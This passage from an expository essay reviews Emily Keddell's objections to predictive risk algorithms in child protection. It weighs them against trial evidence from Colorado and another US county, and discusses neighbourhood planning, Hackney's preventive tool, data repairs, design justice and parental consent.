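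Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Among 3,431 children from the trial's first year, there were about 21 injury-related hospital visits per 100 children without the score and 15 per 100 with it, a fall of 29 percent. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. Visits for cancer and COVID-19, which screening should not affect, did not change, so the fall was probably not just due to parents becoming warier of hospitals. Because the outcome data came from hospitals, the trial largely avoids the circularity that Keddell found in the Allegheny evaluation.

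Teams with the score investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Although the county had not given investigators the score, they found injuries on about 11 percent of screened-in children, up from 6 percent. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events more often. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved workers some effort in piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. These findings count against Keddell's fears that workers would defer to a high score and stop discussing context.

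The results on race also go against her expectations. Teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children when they couldn't see the score, but investigated both groups at similar rates when they could. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

State law prevented the researchers from testing decisions by the algorithm alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score did better than this on child harm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. That fits Keddell's warning that models reproduce inequalities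 in the records and supports her defence of professional discretion.

The trial has other limits. The county was richer than average and 92 percent White. Its workers had helped design the tool, had been trained in when to disagree with it and made decisions as a group. A lone screener facing a "mandatory" notice might behave differently. The researchers had not originally planned to restrict the hospital analysis to the first year's children, although including everyone gave similar results. The fall in visits that doctors explicitly coded as maltreatment was too small to distinguish from chance. Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, co-led the research programme that supported the trial.

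### Whether the effect lasts

Evidence from another large county, in the western United States, is less encouraging. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool that the county introduced in December 2021. Because of a technical constraint, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. When scores were available, teams screened in fewer lower-risk families and sent more of the screened-in families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Decisions about higher-risk families barely changed. All the effects were small and faded over the months, even though teams seemed to consult the tool more often. The effects may have faded because teams had already learned what they could from the tool, or because they had learned to ignore it.

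The same study contains some evidence that teams deferred to the score. The score came with a colour, from green to red. Families just above the line between orange and red had nearly the same predicted risk as families just below it, but teams were more likely to investigate them. There was no such effect at two of the other three colour changes, and at the lowest one teams were less likely to screen in families just above the line.

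This study is weaker than the Colorado trial. Morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different notifications. The abstract also describes a comparison of the two sessions before and after the tool's introduction, but the authors say in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. Vaithianathan has an interest in the results as a developer of such tools.

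Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could give scores more influence by investigating high-risk families unless the team explains why not. This would increase the pressure Keddell describes, because anyone who disagreed with the score would have to defend that choice on the record. The Colorado results suggest the gain might be modest. Grimon and Mills calculated that investigating every child with a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, while teams free to use their judgment had already achieved most of the available reduction in harm.

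### What parents know about the score

Neither study measured parents' trust in their social workers. In the Colorado county, families often never learned of a report that the team had screened out, and the investigators who visited the other families did not normally know the score. Parents therefore had little opportunity to feel labelled by it, and the trial cannot show how they would react if they knew about the score.

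Keeping the score from investigators may protect their relationship with the family, but it does not help parents who want to challenge the information behind the visit. Keddell thinks families have a right to know how an agency has interpreted their score and to dispute it. Respecting that right would expose more parents to the stigma she fears, and an agency would need to test whether explaining the score carefully could prevent that stigma.

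The studies also did little to test the idea of the moral crumple zone. They measured what teams decided and what happened to children, but did not follow workers who overrode a high score for a child who later came to serious harm.

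## Which uses of risk algorithms Keddell would accept

Officials proposed three uses for New Zealand's model: scoring every baby at birth and offering help to the families with the highest scores, sorting reports at intake, and planning services by neighbourhood. Whether Keddell would accept the model depends on the use. In a university talk, *Predictive risk tools in child welfare*, Keddell suggested that a tool's fairness depends on its data, what an agency uses it for, and how it compares with other ways of doing the same job.

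### Babies, reports and neighbourhoods

In the 2016 article, Keddell rejected using algorithms to pick out individual families, whether to offer them help or to decide about a report. She thought substantiations were too poor a guide to who would abuse a child.

A working group of officials had already put aside the scoring of babies because its members were not certain enough that the benefits outweighed the risks. They advised waiting until services could respond properly to the children referred. Keddell thought the lack of services was the real problem. The strongest predictors were earlier contacts with child protection, so agencies probably knew most of the high-risk families already and had little to offer them short of removing a child. This could be true even though the ministry estimated that at least half of the flagged newborns were unknown to services, because a baby can have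 no file while the mother or an older sibling has a long one. Keddell wrote that the cancelled observational study could have settled the point.

John Fluke, an American researcher who reviewed the model for the ministry, also warned that if the ministry referred a family to a service that did not work, officials might later treat the family's lack of progress as a reason to remove the child. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin doubt that the ministry had the resources to help as many families as intensively as the plan required.

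Keddell expected that practitioners at intake would treat a score as solid knowledge. They might then intrude too far on a high-scoring family, or pass over a low-scoring one where a child was in serious danger. In the article, she still allows for statistical aids such as actuarial tools, provided that the predictors reflect the actual incidence of abuse and the worker combines the result with a current assessment of the family.

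An agency can meet the second condition through how it organises its work. The first is much harder to meet, because New Zealand had no national study of how much abuse occurs, and Keddell later quoted researchers who thought an accurate rate was probably impossible to obtain. A strict reading of the first condition would rule out most existing checklists as well as predictive risk models. Social workers without a tool would fail it too, since their experience comes from the same skewed set of reported families. The condition works better as a matter of degree, with more caution when the data are a poorer measure of real harm.

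Keddell preferred planning by neighbourhood. Analysts would use the data to find areas where many children face several risks, and the government would fund more services there without naming any family. The New Zealand Treasury was already using the same data in a similar way. Fluke and another reviewer of the model, Aron Shlonsky, also favoured directing resources to places. The main advantage is that mistakes do less harm. If analysts overestimate the need in a suburb, it gets a parenting group or a drug clinic that another suburb needed more, but nobody has labelled a parent a likely abuser.

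The maps would still reproduce faults in the records. Among the three offices compared earlier, Wairoa had the highest share of children notified but the lowest share with a substantiated finding, so a planner would rank it first or last depending on which measure they used. Keddell's article also describes British research by Bywaters and colleagues, who found that poor children in small areas surrounded by wealthier ones had far more contact with child protection than equally poor children in uniformly deprived districts. A map of such contact partly shows where agencies intervene most readily. Planners could avoid some of these problems by using figures on income, housing and health, but they would then have little need for a model of child abuse.

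### Voluntary help in Hackney

Planning by area does not settle which families get help when a service has too few places. The London borough of Hackney used an algorithm to find the families who most needed its preventive services. Steve Liddicott defended this in the social work magazine Community Care, arguing that when budgets shrink, finding such families earlier could keep some children out of the child protection system. Keddell and Tony Stanley, who had recently been chief social worker for Birmingham's children's services, replied in the same magazine in 2018.

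They accepted that choosing whom to offer help is "relatively benign", because a family can decline help but not an investigation. But they thought the practice could still do harm, and their first worry was what happens after a family says no.

Suppose the council's software flags a mother because of rent arrears, a police visit and her son's absences from school. A support worker offers help she never asked for, and she declines. If the council records the refusal and the model uses it as a predictor, her score may rise the next time the software runs. A higher score could bring a less voluntary visit. Keddell and Stanley thought the model would "probably" treat refusal as a new risk, though they gave no evidence that Hackney's model did. To prevent this, a council would have to keep refusals out of the model's data and away from staff who later assess the family, since a social worker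 can draw the same conclusion from a note on file.

They also asked how a worker could explain to a family that the day's computations had prompted the visit. Hackney had not obtained explicit consent to use people's records in this way. Explanations are even harder when a private company controls the software. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* mentions Xantura, which was developing predictive tools with British councils. A freedom of information request for the predictors in its tool largely failed on grounds of commercial sensitivity.

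Keddell and Stanley also objected that Liddicott took the cuts as given, which turned a shortage of services into a problem of "accurate fit". If 1,000 families need help and the council cuts its places from 500 to 200, 800 families will go without a place even if the algorithm is perfect. The software also costs money that could have paid for more places.

This is a good argument against presenting an algorithm as a substitute for funding, but a weaker one against using an algorithm at all, because somebody still has to choose the 200 families, and the choice matters more when there are fewer places. A council would need to know how many places it could fund with the money for the software, and whether the algorithm selects families better than referrals from teachers and health visitors do. Keddell and Stanley asked what the system had cost, but their article gives no figure.

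### Repairs to the data

Some of Keddell's objections would be weaker if developers had better data. She considers several fixes in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, and each solves part of the problem.

Hospital admissions for injury would be a firmer outcome to train on than substantiations. Deaths from abuse would be firmer still, but there are too few to support prediction, and Keddell thinks that combining them with admissions would make the results less clear. Misleading correlations would remain in any case. Suppose children in cheap rented housing have more falls because the stairs are unsafe. A model trained on injuries could give their parents high scores, and a social worker might then look for poor parenting when the landlord should be fixing the stairs. Developers can fairly reply that a model only predicts outcomes and does not identify causes. Keddell answers that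 when an agency responds to a score by intervening in the family, it acts as though the cause lies there.

The ministry's analysts had tried adding health records to their model and dropped them because they did not improve accuracy, although earlier research links premature birth, parents' mental illness and substance abuse to maltreatment. This made Keddell suspect that the model was reproducing patterns of surveillance. A less troubling explanation is that some of the health data may have been redundant, because the benefit records already contained a rough indicator of the mother's mental health.

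Another proposed remedy is to stop deleting the records of investigations that found no abuse. It was suggested for a tool that child protection officials in Chicago dropped. The tool, built by Eckerd Connect and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, estimated a child's chance of being killed or severely injured within two years. It put the chance at 90 percent or more for some 4,000 children, yet it missed children who did come to serious harm.

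The technical case for keeping records of cleared allegations is sound. If a worker investigates two similar families, substantiates abuse in one and clears the other, deleting the second record leaves the model with only the substantiated case, so it will overestimate the risk for families of that kind. But some American states delete such records so that a cleared allegation does not count against a parent when the next report arrives. Keeping them would weaken that protection, most of all for Black and poor families, whom people report more readily. Keddell did not want accuracy to override that protection. An agency could protect individual parents from old allegations by keeping the records without names and using them only for training, but the model would still learn any bias in who gets reported.

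Even complete records would miss abuse that nobody reports. Keddell argues that because most abuse happens at home, measuring its true incidence would take extreme surveillance. The British government tried a milder form of surveillance with ContactPoint, a database meant to hold information on every child. Ministers set it up after the killing of Victoria Climbié, a girl whose injuries many professionals had known about. The government closed it in 2010 over concerns about privacy, surveillance of families and how well it worked. Keddell observes that the public often objects to such systems when they cover middle-class families, but less so when they mainly affect poor families.

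Developers have also been slow to fix the problems they can fix. In 2025, Bull and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning models for child protection. According to the summary in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), all 11 had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in method that could distort the results. Only four of the models took account of fairness between groups.

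### From the "wrong question" to partial remedies

Keddell's objections changed little between 2015 and 2026, but she became more specific about what might reduce the harm. In the 2015 post on Reimagining Social Work, she called the search for families who would become abusive "the wrong question". She argued that the government should ask how to reduce known causes of abuse, by cutting poverty, treating addiction, supporting people who grew up in care and attaching family support to services that everyone uses. In the 2016 article, she added neighbourhood planning to this list. By 2019 she was distinguishing voluntary help from investigation, weighing the different outcomes an algorithm could be trained to predict and accepting that workers often override a score.

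In her latest statement, the June 2026 encyclopedia entry *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, Keddell (2026) repeats the earlier objections. She writes that mitigation "can only be partial". Without endorsing risk scores, she suggests "design justice processes" while developers build a tool and family consent for its use.

Design justice means that the people who will live with a technology share control over its design. In child protection, these would include parents whom agencies have investigated and young people who have been in care. They might reject the tool altogether, or ask for one that predicts which families would benefit from better housing. Sharing control goes further than consultation. Keddell says Allegheny County involved the community considerably, but the county still did not disclose the model's weights. Parents also start from a weak position,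 because officials may see them as potential abusers and discount what they say.

Other social workers are developing similar ideas. *Social work & technology* (Keddell and Ballantyne, 2026) introduces a journal issue in which Van Katwyk and colleagues argue that the people most affected by AI systems should lead their development. Māori could also control the data used in these systems, which is the aim of the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga. Shared design could change what a tool predicts and who may see the result, but the tool would still lack records of unreported abuse and would still judge each family by the average for a group.

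Most of Keddell's other recent writing is about how people make decisions. The University of Otago lists her 2025 and 2026 studies of why school staff and police report families, and an October 2025 lecture, "Alternative futures in child protection". Keddell and six co-authors describe one alternative in *Shifting Power at the Front Door* (2025). In a small New Zealand city, staff from Oranga Tamariki and Tai Timu Tai Pari, a collective of Māori community agencies, hold a meeting called the tēpu, or table, several times a week to decide together how to respond to new reports. Local people may know that an aunt has moved in to help, which a database would not show, and the community agencies can support families whose reports Oranga Tamariki closes.

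Participants said that trust had grown and the two sides shared more information. They still clashed over moderate-risk cases, who had legal authority and what information they could share, especially in the most serious cases. The evaluation, whose research team included people from both organisations, relied on interviews and group discussions. It did not test whether children were safer than under ordinary screening or with a risk score.

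### Consent where contact is compulsory

Consent is easiest to arrange in a voluntary service. If a mother wants home visits, a nurse could ask her permission to link her records, then show her the score and let her correct mistakes. The mother would have to be free to refuse without losing the visits or having her refusal recorded on her file.

Keddell's consent condition, if taken seriously, would probably rule out scoring at intake and leave only voluntary uses. At intake, a screener often decides before anyone has contacted the parents, and ringing them to ask permission could warn a person who is hurting a child. Parents who know the agency can investigate them and ask a court to remove their children may agree for fear that refusing will look like guilt. A tool may also use the records of other adults in the household, and a mother cannot consent for her partner or her own parents.

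Some ethicists think protecting children from harm should count for more than data privacy. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* cites Tim Dare, who reviewed the New Zealand model, as an example of using child protection to justify some false positives and the use of data without consent. Once someone has reported a child, agencies already share information without asking the parents, so a score adds less intrusion than it would for a family nobody has reported. Vaithianathan also objected to delay and, according to a post on Reimagining Social Work, thought it was unethical for the ministry not to use the model as intended.

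Keddell replies that extreme harm is rare, false positives are common and the linked data cover many families in which no one will ever find abuse. This reply is strongest against scoring every newborn and weaker against scoring at intake, where somebody has raised a concern about a particular child. The Colorado trial also suggests that requiring consent at intake could have a drawback, because injuries fell in a county where families often did not know that anyone had reported them.

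Keddell argues that a family's right to dispute a score matters more when an agency has used the family's data without consent. The agency could let the family dispute the score after screening, so that this doesn't delay a decision about a child in danger.
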